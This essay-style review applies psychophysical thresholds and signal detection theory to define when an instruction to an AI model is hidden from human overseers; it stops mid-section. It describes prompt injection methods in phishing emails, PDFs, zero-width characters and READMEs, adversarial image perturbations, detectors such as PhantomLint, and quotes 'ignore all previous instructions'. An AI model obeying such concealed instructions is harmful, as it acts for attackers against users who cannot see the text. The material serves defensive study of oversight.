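# Using perceptual thresholds to define what counts as a hidden instruction to a model

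## What it means to hide an instruction from an overseer

In work on AI, a hidden instruction is content that a model takes in and acts on while the people who use or supervise the model do not know it is there. Papers and safety reports often describe such content as "invisible" or "imperceptible", which are claims about human perception. Psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures how physical stimuli relate to perception, has had methods for testing such claims since Gustav Fechner set out the classical ones in 1860. Much of the literature on AI makes these claims without using those methods to test them.

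On October 7, 2026, the email-security company Barracuda described a phishing email containing text that was meant for an AI assistant and that the recipient did not see. Mascellino (2026) summarised the findings in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* for Infosecurity Magazine. The email looked like ordinary internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it past filters that judge senders by reputation. It had a password-protected attachment, with the password in the body of the email, and opening the attachment would lead to stolen credentials or malware. If the recipient overlooked the email, the hidden text could lead the assistant to present it as legitimate or urgent when summarising the inbox, and so send the recipient back to it. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. Its *Threat Spotlight* (2025) had described malicious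 prompts inside benign-looking emails at least a year earlier.

### Models, manipulations and overseers

An assistant of this sort runs on a large language model, a program trained on text to produce text. A multimodal model also takes in images, and sometimes sound or video. It receives a picture as a grid of numbers, typically three for each pixel (red, green and blue), each between 0 and 255. A component called an encoder converts the grid into a form the model can process alongside words. A person who opens the same file instead receives light from a screen, at some brightness and from some distance.

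Prompt injection is text or other content in a model's input that the model follows as an instruction even though it did not come from the user. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a user who asks an agent (a model that can take actions as well as answer questions) to read recent emails and draft replies to meeting requests. One email, apparently from a vendor, contains instructions in white text to forward messages with the word "confidential" to an outside address. Anthropic calls this text "invisible to you but processed by the agent".

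An adversarial perturbation is a small computed change to an image or sound that alters a model's output, and it need not contain any words. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) altered images so that a model gave exactly the same answers as before but with misleading levels of confidence, high on wrong answers and low on right ones. Nothing in those images instructs the model. Attackers can also hide ordinary text that contains no instructions. Cyber Daily's *Barracuda warns of AI-era resurgence in ‘text salting’ phishing attacks* (2026) describes more than a million phishing emails padded with harmless text that recipients could not see but email scanners read, which helped the messages get past the scanners. Manipulation is the broader term for any change that someone makes to an input in order to alter what the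 model does.

The overseer is the person others rely on to check what a model reads or does. In the phishing case, that is the email's recipient, but an IT analyst who opens the message's source code is also an overseer. If the sender put the instruction in a comment in that code, the recipient doesn't see it, because mail programs don't display comments, while the analyst sees it as a line of plain text. So to call an instruction hidden, we have to specify whom it is hidden from and what that person was looking at.

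### Not displayed, too faint, or unnoticed

An overseer can miss an instruction in at least three ways, and writers tend to use the same terms for all of them.

An instruction can be hidden because it never appears on the screen. Comments in an email's code and zero-width characters, both on Barracuda's list of common techniques, are hidden this way, and so is a great deal of text that nobody placed with bad intent. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) records what 1,886 releases of coding agents, programs that write and run software for a user, sent to their models. Around a test prompt of 21 characters, the latest versions sent between 29,387 and 124,873 characters, much of it instructions and descriptions of tools. Even at the lower figure, the user's own words made up less than 0.1% of the request. Two of the agents sometimes added a message thanking the user for the context, presented as the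 model's although the model had not written it. None of this involved an attacker, so keeping text off the screen is not in itself a sign of wrongdoing.

An instruction can also reach the screen but be too faint to perceive. Low-contrast lettering over a photograph can be this faint, as can an adversarial perturbation spread thinly across a whole picture. Anthropic's white text is a borderline case. If the page behind it is also white, the mail program draws the letters in the same colour as their background, so readers have no difference to detect, however good their eyesight. If the letters are very slightly grey, there is a difference, but it may be too small to perceive.

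The remaining possibility is that the overseer could perceive the instruction but doesn't notice it, as when someone skimming a forty-page contract misses a sentence on page 31. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) deals with agents that act in homes and on roads, where stop signs and warning labels in the agent's view implicitly constrain its plans. A person in the same room might look at such a label and give it no thought, since it isn't addressed to anyone in particular.

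These cases call for different evidence. To show that text never reached the screen, an investigator compares the file with what the recipient's software displays, without testing perception. Showing that an instruction is too faint requires tests of what people can see or hear. Whether people notice an instruction depends on their task, the time available and what they expect, so the investigator has to watch them work. The cases also need different remedies. Barracuda recommends stripping hidden elements and invisible characters before content reaches an AI system, which is sensible against undisplayed text but does nothing about a faint pattern in a photograph's pixels or a legible sign.

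### Threshold, just-noticeable difference and psychometric function

Suppose a radio in a quiet room is playing so quietly that a listener is not sure whether it is on. An experimenter marks out two short periods, plays the radio in one of them at random, and asks the listener to say which. A listener who hears nothing will still be right half the time. The threshold is the strength at which people perceive a stimulus at a stated rate, such as 75% correct in a two-way choice like this one. The rate is a convention, and other experimenters ask "did you hear it?" and take the volume at which people answer yes on half the trials. A threshold is therefore hard to interpret without its rate and task.

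The just-noticeable difference, or JND, is the smallest change that people notice at a stated rate, such as a change in the volume of a radio that is already playing. For loudness it is around one decibel. The JND usually grows with the starting level. Ernst Weber found this in the nineteenth century with lifted weights, and Weber's law states it as ΔI / I = k, where I is the starting intensity, ΔI is the change that people just notice and k is a roughly constant fraction. Someone who can just notice 20 grams added to one kilogram will need about 40 grams added to two. The law holds approximately for many senses, but not all. The JND applies to adversarial perturbations because they alter a picture or recording that already has content, so people would have to notice a difference to detect them. Faint letters on a blank page are closer to a quiet radio in a silent room, where the question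 is whether people detect anything at all.

If the experimenter repeats the two-way test at many volumes and plots the share of correct answers against volume, the result is a psychometric function: the curve that relates the strength of a stimulus to how often people detect it. It typically has the shape of a stretched S, and a common way to write it is

ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) F(x)

Here x is the strength of the stimulus and ψ(x) is the share of correct answers. The guessing rate γ is 0.5 in a two-way choice, λ is the small share of trials lost to lapses of attention, and F(x) rises from 0 to 1 as the stimulus gets stronger. If we ignore lapses and set ψ to 0.75, F is 0.5. On this simple account of guessing, a listener at the 75% threshold hears the radio about half the time and guesses on the rest, so an instruction at that threshold is far from hidden.

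The curve also has no step. In the 1880s, Charles Peirce and Joseph Jastrow tested how well people could tell nearly equal weights apart, and argued from the results that there is no point below which a difference goes wholly undetected. Small chances of detection also add up across viewers. If each of ten viewers independently has a one-in-ten chance of spotting a manipulation, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Anyone who claims that something is imperceptible therefore needs to state how likely a viewer is to detect it and how many viewers the claim covers. They also need to distinguish failing to see something from being reluctant to report it, which psychophysicists do with a measure called d′ ("d-prime").

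### How papers use "imperceptible"

Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models*, list "invisibility" as one of two defining properties of their manipulation. They define it as changing no colour value in the image by more than 16 steps on the scale of 0 to 255. They write that this cap works by "ensuring that the injected prompt remains imperceptible to human observers", but they did not test it on any observers, so the cap is a proxy for visibility. Elsewhere they call the injection "relatively more imperceptible" and the changes "difficult to notice". Both claims are weaker than invisibility, and the second is as much about attention as eyesight.

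*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces adversarial attacks as changes that mislead models "while remaining imperceptible to humans" and, to its credit, reports a test with human viewers. With the same cap of 16, viewers asked to label images as altered or clean identified roughly four in ten of the altered ones. The two papers alter images by different methods, so the result does not carry over to the images of Ding and colleagues, but it does show that staying within the cap does not guarantee invisibility. Viewers still missed most of the altered images, so "often missed" would have been a fair description.

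Other papers rely on software rather than human viewers to judge whether a change is visible. *Anti-I2V* (2026) describes a way to alter personal photographs so that others cannot easily turn them into fake videos. It assesses "imperceptibility" mainly with two standard formulas for image similarity, but acknowledges that these reflect human vision imperfectly. It argues that the formulas underrate its method, which makes colour changes that people notice less than the scores suggest. This may be true, but only a test with human viewers could confirm it.

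Khanmohammadi and colleagues used a cap of 8, half the size, and do not claim that their changes are invisible. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) go further in *SCOOTER* and give "invisible" a definition that can be tested. They study altered images with no cap on pixel change, such as ones in which an attacker has recoloured a wall. They found that many earlier papers on such images do not assess how the images look to people, while others rely on automated scores that predict human perception poorly. Under their definition, people rate how modified each image looks, and the average rating for altered images must fall within a stated tolerance of the average for real ones. All six methods they tested failed, in a study with 346 participants.

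### When has a writer earned the word?

The question is whether measurements of perception can establish when an instruction to a model is "imperceptible", and what that would imply for claims about human oversight. The October phishing email needs no psychophysics, since the text in it was never displayed. Thresholds should be most useful for faint manipulations. For instructions in plain view, they help only to show that people would miss a manipulation. If attentive people who know what to look for cannot find it, busy people almost certainly won't find it under the same viewing conditions. But if attentive people do find it in a test, that is only weak evidence that anyone would notice it during an ordinary working day.

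Using "imperceptible" loosely can lead readers to dismiss a human check that would catch a fair share of attacks. It can also lead them to assume that a person would catch anything not described as imperceptible, which nobody has measured either. Barracuda recommends human approval for payments and for changes to a vendor's details. An approver who phones the vendor can stop a fraudulent transfer without having seen the instruction behind it, but one who relies only on the assistant's summary is reading text that the hidden instruction may already have shaped.

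## Establish what the overseer sees and what the model receives

Anyone who wants to call an instruction hidden should first write down two paths from the source file, one to the overseer's screen and one to the model. The path to the screen includes the program that opened the file, the zoom level, the pages the overseer scrolled through, and whether they opened the file or only read a summary. The path to the model includes every piece of software that extracted, converted, shortened or shrank the content. The second path is usually harder to write down because much of that software runs out of sight on a company's servers.

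### A web page, a PDF and a picture

A browser downloads a page's source code, uses style rules to work out where each element goes and how it looks, and draws the result. Like a mail program, it leaves out comments, and a style rule can also stop it from drawing ordinary text. What a model receives depends on the assistant, so an instruction in the page can reach one assistant's model and not another's. Some assistants pass on the source code, including comments. Others extract the text first, which usually removes the comments but can keep text that the browser did not draw. An assistant that takes a screenshot passes on only what the browser drew.

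In a PDF, the text an overseer sees can differ from the text a model receives. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) explains that a PDF contains commands for drawing shapes on a page, and software that extracts the text has to recover it separately, often from a table that links character codes to letters. These tables support searching, copying and screen readers, but the PDF standard does not require them to match the shapes on the page. Liu and Ming built files with 25 kinds of mismatch and sent them to seven commercial AI services. Depending on the service, between 12 and 21 of the 25 kinds led the model, in at least one of ten attempts, to report a claim or an answer that no rendered page showed. When they removed the mismatch but kept the visible page and the question the same, this happened in none of 1,260 runs.

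The path a file takes to a model depends on the service as well as the model. GPT-5.4 was open to 21 of the mismatches through OpenAI's developer interface and to 17 through Microsoft's cloud. For short documents, Gemini 3 was open to 12 through Google's developer interface and to none in Google's web chat. Liu and Ming then padded the files with harmless pages. The web chat was still open to none at 80 pages, but it was open to 21 at 120 pages, and the user got no sign of the change. They suspect that the service switches from page images to extracted text for long documents because images cost more to process. That would fit the results, but they could not inspect the service to check.

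OpenAI's software sends a PDF to the model as both extracted text and page images, according to the developer documentation in *File inputs*. It extracts only the text from Word files and slide decks. For spreadsheets, it sends up to the first 1,000 rows of each sheet and adds a model-written summary. Anthropic's *PDF support* describes the same pairing for PDFs, except that one interface on Amazon's cloud sends only text unless the developer turns on citations. Gemini receives documents other than PDFs as plain text, without charts or formatting, according to Google's *Document understanding*. So a person may be looking at a chart, or at row 1,400 of a spreadsheet, that the model never received. The model can also receive text that the person can't see, because the text extracted from a PDF includes any undisplayed text, even when page images are sent with it.

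Investigators should also keep the original file. In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) note that converting a PDF to plain text removes the evidence that a sentence was off the page or in white letters. They gave the extracted text to PromptGuard, Meta's text-only filter, which caught about a quarter of the files with hidden instructions. Their own detector, which also used the PDF's structure, caught 971 of 973, with 78 false alarms among 1,946 harmless files. This comparison probably overstates what structure adds, because they had trained their detector on files of the same kind, all synthetic and one page long, and detectors that used structure without the text did much worse.

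Software also usually shrinks large pictures before a model receives them. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* measures images in patches, which are small square tiles. A picture of 6,000 by 6,000 pixels comes to 35,344 patches at its original size and 2,500 after resizing at the "high" setting. That leaves about one pixel for every fourteen in the original, or roughly 1,600 pixels a side. Anthropic limits the longer side to 1,568 or 2,576 pixels, depending on the model. Shrinking merges or discards pixels, so it can remove detail that a person sees in the original and produce patterns that a person would not see there. For example, a fine checkerboard of single black and white pixels looks grey from a normal distance, but software that keeps only every second pixel in each direction may turn it solid black.

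An overseer who has studied only the full-size picture has not seen the resized version the model received. Anthropic recommends that developers resize images themselves before uploading them, so that their copy is identical to the one Claude gets. The advice is meant to keep coordinates accurate, but an overseer could also use it to inspect the same image the model receives.

### Three readers of the same evidence

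*Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of analysis to digital forensics, where the suspect controls the files an examiner has to read. The paper distinguishes three readers of the evidence: software tools that follow fixed rules, the human examiner, and the model. A manipulation is *visible* to a reader who notices it in routine work. It is *hidden* if the reader processes the content but cannot judge it from that alone, and *unreachable* if the reader cannot examine it at all. A perception gap exists when a manipulation's status differs between readers.

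Their table follows in slightly simplified wording. It assumes that the tools extract text and metadata but cannot read text in pictures, that the examiner looks at rendered documents without opening the metadata, and that the model takes only text.

| Where the content is | Concealment | Tools | Human | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body text | none | visible | visible | visible |
| PDF text | white on white | visible | hidden | visible |
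| Photo metadata | not displayed | visible | hidden | visible, or unreachable if it gets only the image |
| File name | none | visible | visible | visible |
| Image | text saved as a picture | unreachable | visible | unreachable, but visible to a model that takes images |
| Text in an image | low contrast | unreachable | hidden | visible |
| Body text | look-alike characters | unreachable | hidden | visible, or hidden if software standardises the characters first |
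| Image | adversarial perturbation | unreachable | hidden | hidden |

Breitinger and colleagues did not study examiners, so the "human" column is their judgement of what a typical examiner would miss. They also stress that the table describes one set-up. An examiner who reads the extracted text instead will see the white-on-white sentence.

The table's "hidden" entries for the human are too coarse for a claim about perception. They group white text on a white page with low-contrast lettering and perturbations, which some people might see on some screens. The table also counts a perturbation as hidden from the model because the model does not detect it, yet the perturbation can still change the model's output. The low-contrast row makes sense only for a model that takes images, but the table is meant for one that doesn't.

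In one demonstration, the model received less than the examiner could see. A disk held two photographs of rhinoceroses and a note claiming that an image classifier had identified the animals as triceratops. When asked whether there were any pictures classified as rhinos, a small model, gemma-4-12b, answered that there were none and cited the note. The software linking the model to the evidence delivered every file as text, so the model never received the photographs. When given a way to fetch images, it identified the note as contradicting the photographs. These were single runs, but they show how a human check can work even when the manipulation is in plain view of everyone. An examiner who opened the photographs would have caught the error at once, unlike one who accepted the answer out of automation bias, the tendency to check a machine's result less than one's own work.

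### Comparing the text with the page

Software can look for one kind of perception gap automatically. Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, describes a tool that checks whether the text in a PDF or web page also appears when the page is drawn. It works in four steps:

1. It extracts the text in blocks and picks out passages close in meaning to ten typical phrases, such as "ignore all previous instructions".
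2. For each block with a suspicious passage, it finds the smallest area of the page that the block occupies and makes an image of that area.
3. It runs optical character recognition (OCR), which identifies letters in pictures, on the image.
4. It lists the words that are in the extracted text but missing from the OCR result, and raises an alarm if they overlap with the suspicious passage.

The comparison does not depend on how the text was hidden. If a passage lies off the page, for instance, the image of its area is empty and OCR returns nothing. Harmless documents contain mismatches too, so the search for suspicious phrases reduces false alarms. Liu and Ming's scanner flagged the fonts in 6.8% of 4,722 academic papers, and the 30 font warnings they examined by hand were all harmless.

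Murray reports that PhantomLint found the hidden instruction in all 26 documents he made for the test and in all 113 real ones he collected, mostly CVs and academic preprints. It raised no alarm on six documents with visible instructions. It raised three alarms, all false, on 3,257 papers accepted at a 2025 machine-learning conference, a rate of about 0.09%. That rate comes from a large, natural sample, but the perfect detection rate is less informative because Murray found most of the real documents by searching the web for phrases much like those on the tool's own list. An instruction in unusual wording could get past the first step however well the comparison works.

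The comparison looks for missing words, so it cannot detect a change in their order. In some of the mismatches Liu and Ming built, every word is on the page, but the software extracts a table column by column where a person would read across the rows. The model can then attach a figure to the wrong name.

The other weak point is that PhantomLint uses OCR as a substitute for human vision, and OCR sometimes reads text that a person would miss. Murray found that it could pick out letters at 254 on a white background of 255, so PhantomLint blurs low-contrast areas before reading them. The amount of blur therefore affects which faint text counts as visible, but Murray did not test the setting on people. He sorted the real documents into visible and hidden himself by opening each one in a single viewer.

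### What models do with text that nobody sees

Content that reaches a model does not always affect what it does. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) studied this using Unicode characters that ordinary displays draw with no width. He used these characters to add an invisible instruction to each of 30 trivia questions, telling the model to give a different answer. Across 8,308 outputs from five OpenAI and Anthropic models, he counted how often a model gave only the answer the hidden instruction called for.

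The rate rose sharply when the models could run code, which let them decode the characters. It went from 16.9% to 71.2% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.1% to 20.6% for GPT-5.2, but only from 0.1% to 1.6% for GPT-4o-mini. These figures combine four conditions, and in three of them Graves told the model that hidden characters were present, in most cases with the rules for decoding them. Without these hints, the models followed the instruction at most 1.1% of the time when they couldn't run code and between 0% and 11% of the time when they could. Someone who controls only a document would normally have to rely on the model acting without hints, so the higher rates mainly show what the models could do with them. All five models are also much less capable than today's best.

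The encoding mattered too. With code and hints, GPT-5.2 followed about 70% of the instructions in one of the two encodings and almost none in the other, while Claude Opus 4 followed all of them in that second encoding. A record of the path to the model should therefore include the tools it can use, because showing that the characters arrived does not show that the model could read them.

In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) describes a small experiment closer to everyday use. He made two versions of a school algebra quiz with five problems and an optional challenge. The text layer of the second version also contained a sixth problem, t² − 11t + 24 = 0, and several instructions addressed to AI systems. He compared the rendered pages and found that none of this added content was visible. He then gave each version to Claude and to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and asked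 for a complete answer sheet. Neither added a problem when given the ordinary quiz. Both correctly solved the sixth problem in the altered version (t is 3 or 8), but neither carried out the request for a cryptographic signature or named its model.

Both answer sheets also mentioned that the extra problem was in the text layer and not on the visible quiz. A teacher could have learned of the manipulation from the models' output but could not have found it by looking at the page. Each model had only one run per version, so we can't estimate from this experiment how often assistants volunteer this information.

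### When the two renderings are identical

If a manipulated file and its clean counterpart produce exactly the same pixels on the same screen, viewers have no difference to detect. In a two-way forced choice, they will be right half the time in the long run, and d′, the measure of how well someone can tell the two apart, will be zero. Testing people could even be misleading, because about one in twenty such studies would find a "significant" difference by chance at the usual 5% level.

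An investigator can settle these cases by comparing the manipulated file with a copy that lacks the manipulation. The investigator renders both in the overseer's program at the zoom the overseer used, and software subtracts one image from the other, pixel by pixel, on every page. If every difference is zero, the manipulation was invisible on those pages. Comparing the two extracted texts, or whatever else the model received, shows what the model got that the overseer did not.

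The result holds only for that program and that way of looking. Liu and Ming inspected their pages in ten PDF programs to guard against differences in display. Some text editors mark zero-width characters with a box, and selecting everything on a page can reveal white text. Hidden text can also leave a visible trace. Murray notes that one way of hiding text on a web page leaves its space in the layout, so a reader may see an odd gap. The two renderings then differ, and the reader may notice the manipulation without being able to read the words.

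If any pixel differs, subtracting the images shows where and by how much, but not whether a person would see the difference. A threshold is needed only in this case, to decide whether the difference is visible.

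## Decide what the overseer must fail to notice

If the manipulated page and its clean copy differ by even a few pixels, the overseer has something to find. They could detect it, read it, or recognise it as an instruction that the user did not give. Papers that call an instruction "imperceptible" rarely specify which of these three things people fail to do, though people often do one without doing the next.

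### Detecting, reading and recognising

Detecting a word is easier than seeing what its letters look like. In *Subjective and objective measures of visual awareness converge*, Kiefer, Frühauf and Kammer (2023) flashed six-letter words at 20 volunteers for about 7 milliseconds each. After a variable delay, they showed a mask, a row of meaningless symbols that interrupts visual processing of the word. In one task, the volunteers saw two flashes and picked the one that contained a word. In the other, both flashes contained words, and the volunteers picked the word in capitals. They needed a longer delay before the mask to reach 75% correct in the capitals task than in the detection task, and the difference was larger for low-contrast words. Reading a word takes more than telling capitals from small letters, so the gap between detecting and reading is probably larger.

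The volunteers also rated what they had seen on a four-point scale. The second point, "I saw a glimpse of something, but don't know what it was", would fit an overseer who notices a grey smudge in the margin of a PDF.

People can also see an instruction without understanding it. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) sorts prompt injections along nine dimensions and separates visibility from interpretability. In one of its examples, a web page displays "Reply only with APPROVED." in Base64, which encodes data as ordinary characters. Every visitor can see the string, but hardly anyone could read it without decoding it, while a model may understand it directly. The paper judges visibility relative to a stated view of the page and interpretability relative to a stated reviewer, since reviewers differ in the languages they know and their technical background.

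An overseer who doesn't know what the user asked for may be unable to recognize an injection, however closely they read. Chang and colleagues give the example of a document containing the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." If the user asked for a summary, that sentence is just part of the content, and an agent that obeys it has fallen for an injection. If the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions, the sentence is a legitimate command.

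People also find ordinary explanations for what they read. In the *SusBench* study (2025), researchers added pop-ups, protection plans and promotional offers to websites that participants were using. When interviewers later asked why there had been so many, only four participants (13.8%) suspected that the researchers had planted them, and others thought they were companies' usual advertising.

### A candidate definition

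These distinctions suggest a definition that someone could test:

An instruction is hidden from observer O, at level L, under viewing conditions V, if O's ability to perform L is below a declared bound but the model still acts on the instruction.

L is one of three tasks: detecting, reading or recognising. O is a kind of person, whose training and knowledge of what to look for are described in enough detail that someone else could recruit similar people. V covers the screen, brightness, viewing distance, zoom and time available. If L is recognising, the description must also include the user's request.

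Here is an example of a claim in this form, with invented numbers. Office workers with normal or corrected eyesight view pairs of pages on a laptop at 100% zoom, with ten seconds per pair. They know that some pages contain added text, but they pick out the altered page less than 55% of the time. The model follows the added text in at least 30% of attempts. A test could show any part of this claim to be false, which makes it more useful than calling the text "imperceptible".

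"Ability" means what O can do when trying, which is usually more than O does when busy. The condition about the model excludes text so faint that the model misses it too, and how well models read must be measured separately. If O cannot detect an instruction, O normally cannot read or recognise it either, so failure to detect is the strongest of the three claims. Text that is not displayed is the extreme case of an instruction O cannot detect.

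Researchers have more often defined invisibility by the size of the change to the image. The pixel cap of 16 discussed earlier allowed changes that some viewers saw, but pixel measures can also overstate how visible a change is. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) gives the example of shifting a picture by one pixel, which people barely notice but the usual measures count as large.

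*SoK* (2024) includes an observer in its definition, a mathematical function with human-like abilities that sorts images into adversarial and benign. But it calls simulating human perception of images "a problem lacking a well-established mathematical framework". The definition proposed here avoids that problem by testing people directly.

### Faint text, visible noise and small print

Text can be too faint to read but still noticeable. *Recognition of letters displayed as successive contour fragments* reports an experiment in which 45 people tried to name letters at different contrasts. At the faintest contrast they got 9.67% right, against about 4% for guessing. If we correct for guessing, they saw roughly one letter in seventeen well enough to name it. Nobody could read a sentence at that rate, but an overseer might well notice that text was there.

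An overseer who notices a smudge can zoom in or raise the contrast. That changes V, so an earlier finding that people couldn't read the text no longer applies. Anyone who wants to call faint text hidden should therefore show that people fail to detect it, not just that they can't read it.

The definition gives a technically correct but not very useful answer for visible noise. Everyone may notice a patch of computed static, but if it contains no words, nobody can read it. For manipulations without words, it is better to define "reading" as working out what the manipulation will make the model do.

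Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often anticipate the label a machine would give an image, even one that looked like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that the agreement was weak and came partly from educated guesses based on features such as colour. When they controlled for these factors, agreement fell to near chance. If they are right, people can see this sort of noise but mostly can't interpret it. Calling it "hidden" would then be misleading, because an overseer could reject the picture without understanding what the static does.

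Small print is easy to detect and read, so only recognition is in doubt. In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 people three README files each (guides to installing and using software) with instructions planted in them. Nobody identified a planted instruction as suspicious. Readers reported nothing abnormal in 24 of the 45 reviews, complained only about grammar or odd phrasing in 18, and expressed a vague sense of something inappropriate in three.

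This is good evidence that people reading for another purpose overlook such sentences. It doesn't show that these readers can't recognise them, because Kao and colleagues had asked for comments on clarity and completeness. They chose that task to imitate ordinary reviewing, and they list a test with reviewers looking for suspicious instructions as future work. The sample is also small. With no detections among 15 people, the true share of such readers who would speak up could still be about 18%. The paper's phrase "undetectable by humans under naturalistic review conditions" is too strong, and I would say "overlooked" instead.

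### Arbitrary bounds, sharp eyes and software

One could object that the bound is arbitrary, because detection rises smoothly with strength and nothing in the data marks where "hidden" begins. Balsdon and Clifford (2018), in *Visual processing*, note that there are no theoretical grounds to conclude from any value of d′ that an observer is unaware of something, and that one theorist has justified five different definitions of the threshold for awareness. *Unconscious categorization of sub-millisecond complex images* adds that experimenters who rely on people's reports can set the threshold strictly, where people never report seeing the image, or leniently, where they report it half the time.

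The same is true of drink-driving limits. The risk of a crash rises smoothly with blood alcohol, but legislators still pick a number that police can test drivers against. Choosing the bound after seeing the results would spoil the definition, so researchers should declare it beforehand. They should also publish the measured detection rate next to it, so that readers can apply a stricter bound if they want one. The bound should be stricter for an instruction that many people will see, because small chances of detection add up.

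Observers also differ from one another, and a single average does not show by how much. Balsdon and Clifford had only five observers, all experienced, and still had to use different ranges of delay to take each from guessing to near-perfect detection. The longest delay was 67 milliseconds for one observer and 100 for another. Kiefer and colleagues excluded two of their 23 volunteers because they could detect words even at the shortest delay. That makes sense in a study of awareness, where the words have to be invisible at that delay, but in a study of hidden instructions it would remove the people most likely to notice them.

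Naming O deals with part of this. Kiefer and colleagues tested students aged 19 to 25, and results from young people with good eyesight could overestimate or underestimate what a 60-year-old forensic examiner with weaker eyes and better training would notice. Researchers should also report how the best observers did, since one detection may be enough to stop an attack. A blind overseer may catch white-on-white text that a sighted one misses, because a screen reader will usually read it aloud. Chang and colleagues count assistive technology as part of the view.

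Software can reveal text that people cannot see. The definition allows for this if V includes software such as PhantomLint. But revealing text only helps with detection. As Chang and colleagues point out, showing people hidden content does not establish that they will understand or reject it. If a tool uncovers a Base64 string, the overseer must still decode it and work out whether the user wanted it there.

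### Influence without awareness

The hardest objection is that people may be influenced by things they do not report seeing. If so, it isn't clear whether an instruction is hidden from someone when it affects their choices but not their reports.

Psychologists have argued about this for decades. In the early 1980s, Anthony Marcel reported that people who could not tell whether a word had appeared before a mask could still judge which of two other words was closer to it in meaning. Cheesman and Merikle then tested whether a briefly shown colour word could speed up or slow down responses to a patch of colour. According to Balsdon and Clifford, the pair found no effect when the word was below an objective threshold, meaning that people did no better than chance in a forced choice. In a later study, the pair did find an effect below a subjective threshold, where people mostly reported not seeing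 the word.

The two thresholds lead to opposite readings of the same result. Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues (2025) explain in *New methods, old questions* that when participants do better than chance while reporting no awareness, researchers who use the objective threshold conclude that the participants were aware. Those who use the subjective threshold conclude that the participants perceived something unconsciously.

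Recent evidence has not settled whether the two thresholds differ. *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes* (2015) found no sign that ordinary people perform well without awareness, and concluded that the thresholds are effectively the same. Kiefer and colleagues also found that they matched on average, but in their detection task, volunteers who reported seeing nothing were right about 70% of the time at the longer delays. Micher, Mazenko and Lamy (2024), in *Unconscious Processing Contaminates Objective Measures of Conscious Perception*, argue that unconscious processing can raise forced-choice scores. In their experiment, words or shapes that people rated invisible affected only fast responses, while those they saw affected slow responses too. Jimenez and colleagues answer that the "invisible" stimuli may simply have produced a weaker signal, for example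 because attention wandered.

The question participants are asked can change the result a great deal. In *Behavioral and neural evidence for masked conceptual priming of recollection*, nine of 22 participants said they knew the experiment contained hidden words, and only one said they could identify any. In a forced choice, the group picked the right word 58.7% of the time, against 33% for guessing. A researcher who had only asked people what they noticed would have concluded that almost nobody could read the words.

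### Images that tilt a guess

The most relevant experiments for AI used adversarial perturbations. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) tested whether changes designed to mislead image classifiers also shift human judgements.

In the first experiment, 38 people saw a picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and chose between two labels, such as dog and cat. A perturbation added to the picture pushed classifiers towards the wrong label and changed colour values by up to 32 steps out of 255. People's error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher than with the same perturbation flipped upside down. But changes that large may also have obscured useful parts of the picture, so the later experiments limited them to 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps and gave people unlimited time.

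In these, participants saw two altered versions of one picture side by side and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. Because both versions came from the same original, its actual content could not settle the choice. There were three experiments, each with almost 400 people:

- Both versions showed a real member of the category, with one altered to look more like it to a classifier and the other less.
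- One version had a perturbation towards a category that the picture did not show, and the other had the mirror image of that perturbation.
- One version had a perturbation towards one wrong category and the other towards a different one, and the question alternated between the two.

The last design is the most convincing, because people chose differently from the same pair of pictures depending on the question. If they were just picking the more distorted picture, they would have chosen the same one both times. Across the four caps, people chose the version that the classifiers favoured more often than chance, by 3 to 5 percentage points in the first of these experiments and by 5 to 7 in the other two.

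The effect was tiny but reliable even at a cap of 2. In the experiment with two wrong categories, people's choices matched the perturbation on 52% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A neural network not used to make the perturbations matched it on 85.3%. Elsayed and Mozer (2024) report in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that participants typically felt their choice was arbitrary.

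The experiments don't prove that people perceive perturbations unconsciously or that nobody can see them. Veerabadran and colleagues did not ask participants to pick out altered pictures from clean ones, so the 52% is not a detection rate. In a control experiment, some of the perturbed images looked more distorted than their mirrored counterparts, which suggests that at least some changes were visible. Participants also used their own computers, at unknown distances and brightness, and the researchers collected no data on age.

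The choice of test should depend on which kind of mistake it risks. Someone who claims that an instruction is hidden should use a forced-choice test, because it counts any information the observer picked up, conscious or not. If Micher and colleagues are right that this overstates what people consciously see, the error makes the claim harder to establish, which is safer than making it too easy. A claim that overseers will catch an instruction needs evidence of what they report, because an overseer won't stop a bank transfer over a 52% hunch that feels like a guess.

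A perturbation could also bias the overseer's judgement of a picture, and the definition does not cover that. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that someone could alter a photograph to make a person look more trustworthy, but they did not test this. When they asked people to name what was in a single altered picture, people made few errors even at a cap of 16.

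## Separate what people can see from what they will report

A reviewer who flags nothing may have seen nothing, or may have seen something odd and decided not to mention it. Signal detection theory has separate measures for how well someone can tell two kinds of thing apart and how willing they are to report a difference.

### Two curves and a criterion

Suppose a reviewer goes through a stack of pages, some of which contain added text, and calls each one "altered" or "clean". The theory treats the reviewer's impression of a page as a single number, the evidence, which is higher the odder the page looks. Clean pages vary in score because one has a scanner smudge, another has an unusual font, and the reviewer's own attention and nervous system add noise. The theory usually assumes that these scores follow a bell curve and that the scores of altered pages follow another, centred on a higher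 score. If the added text is faint, the two curves overlap, and some clean pages look odder than some altered ones.

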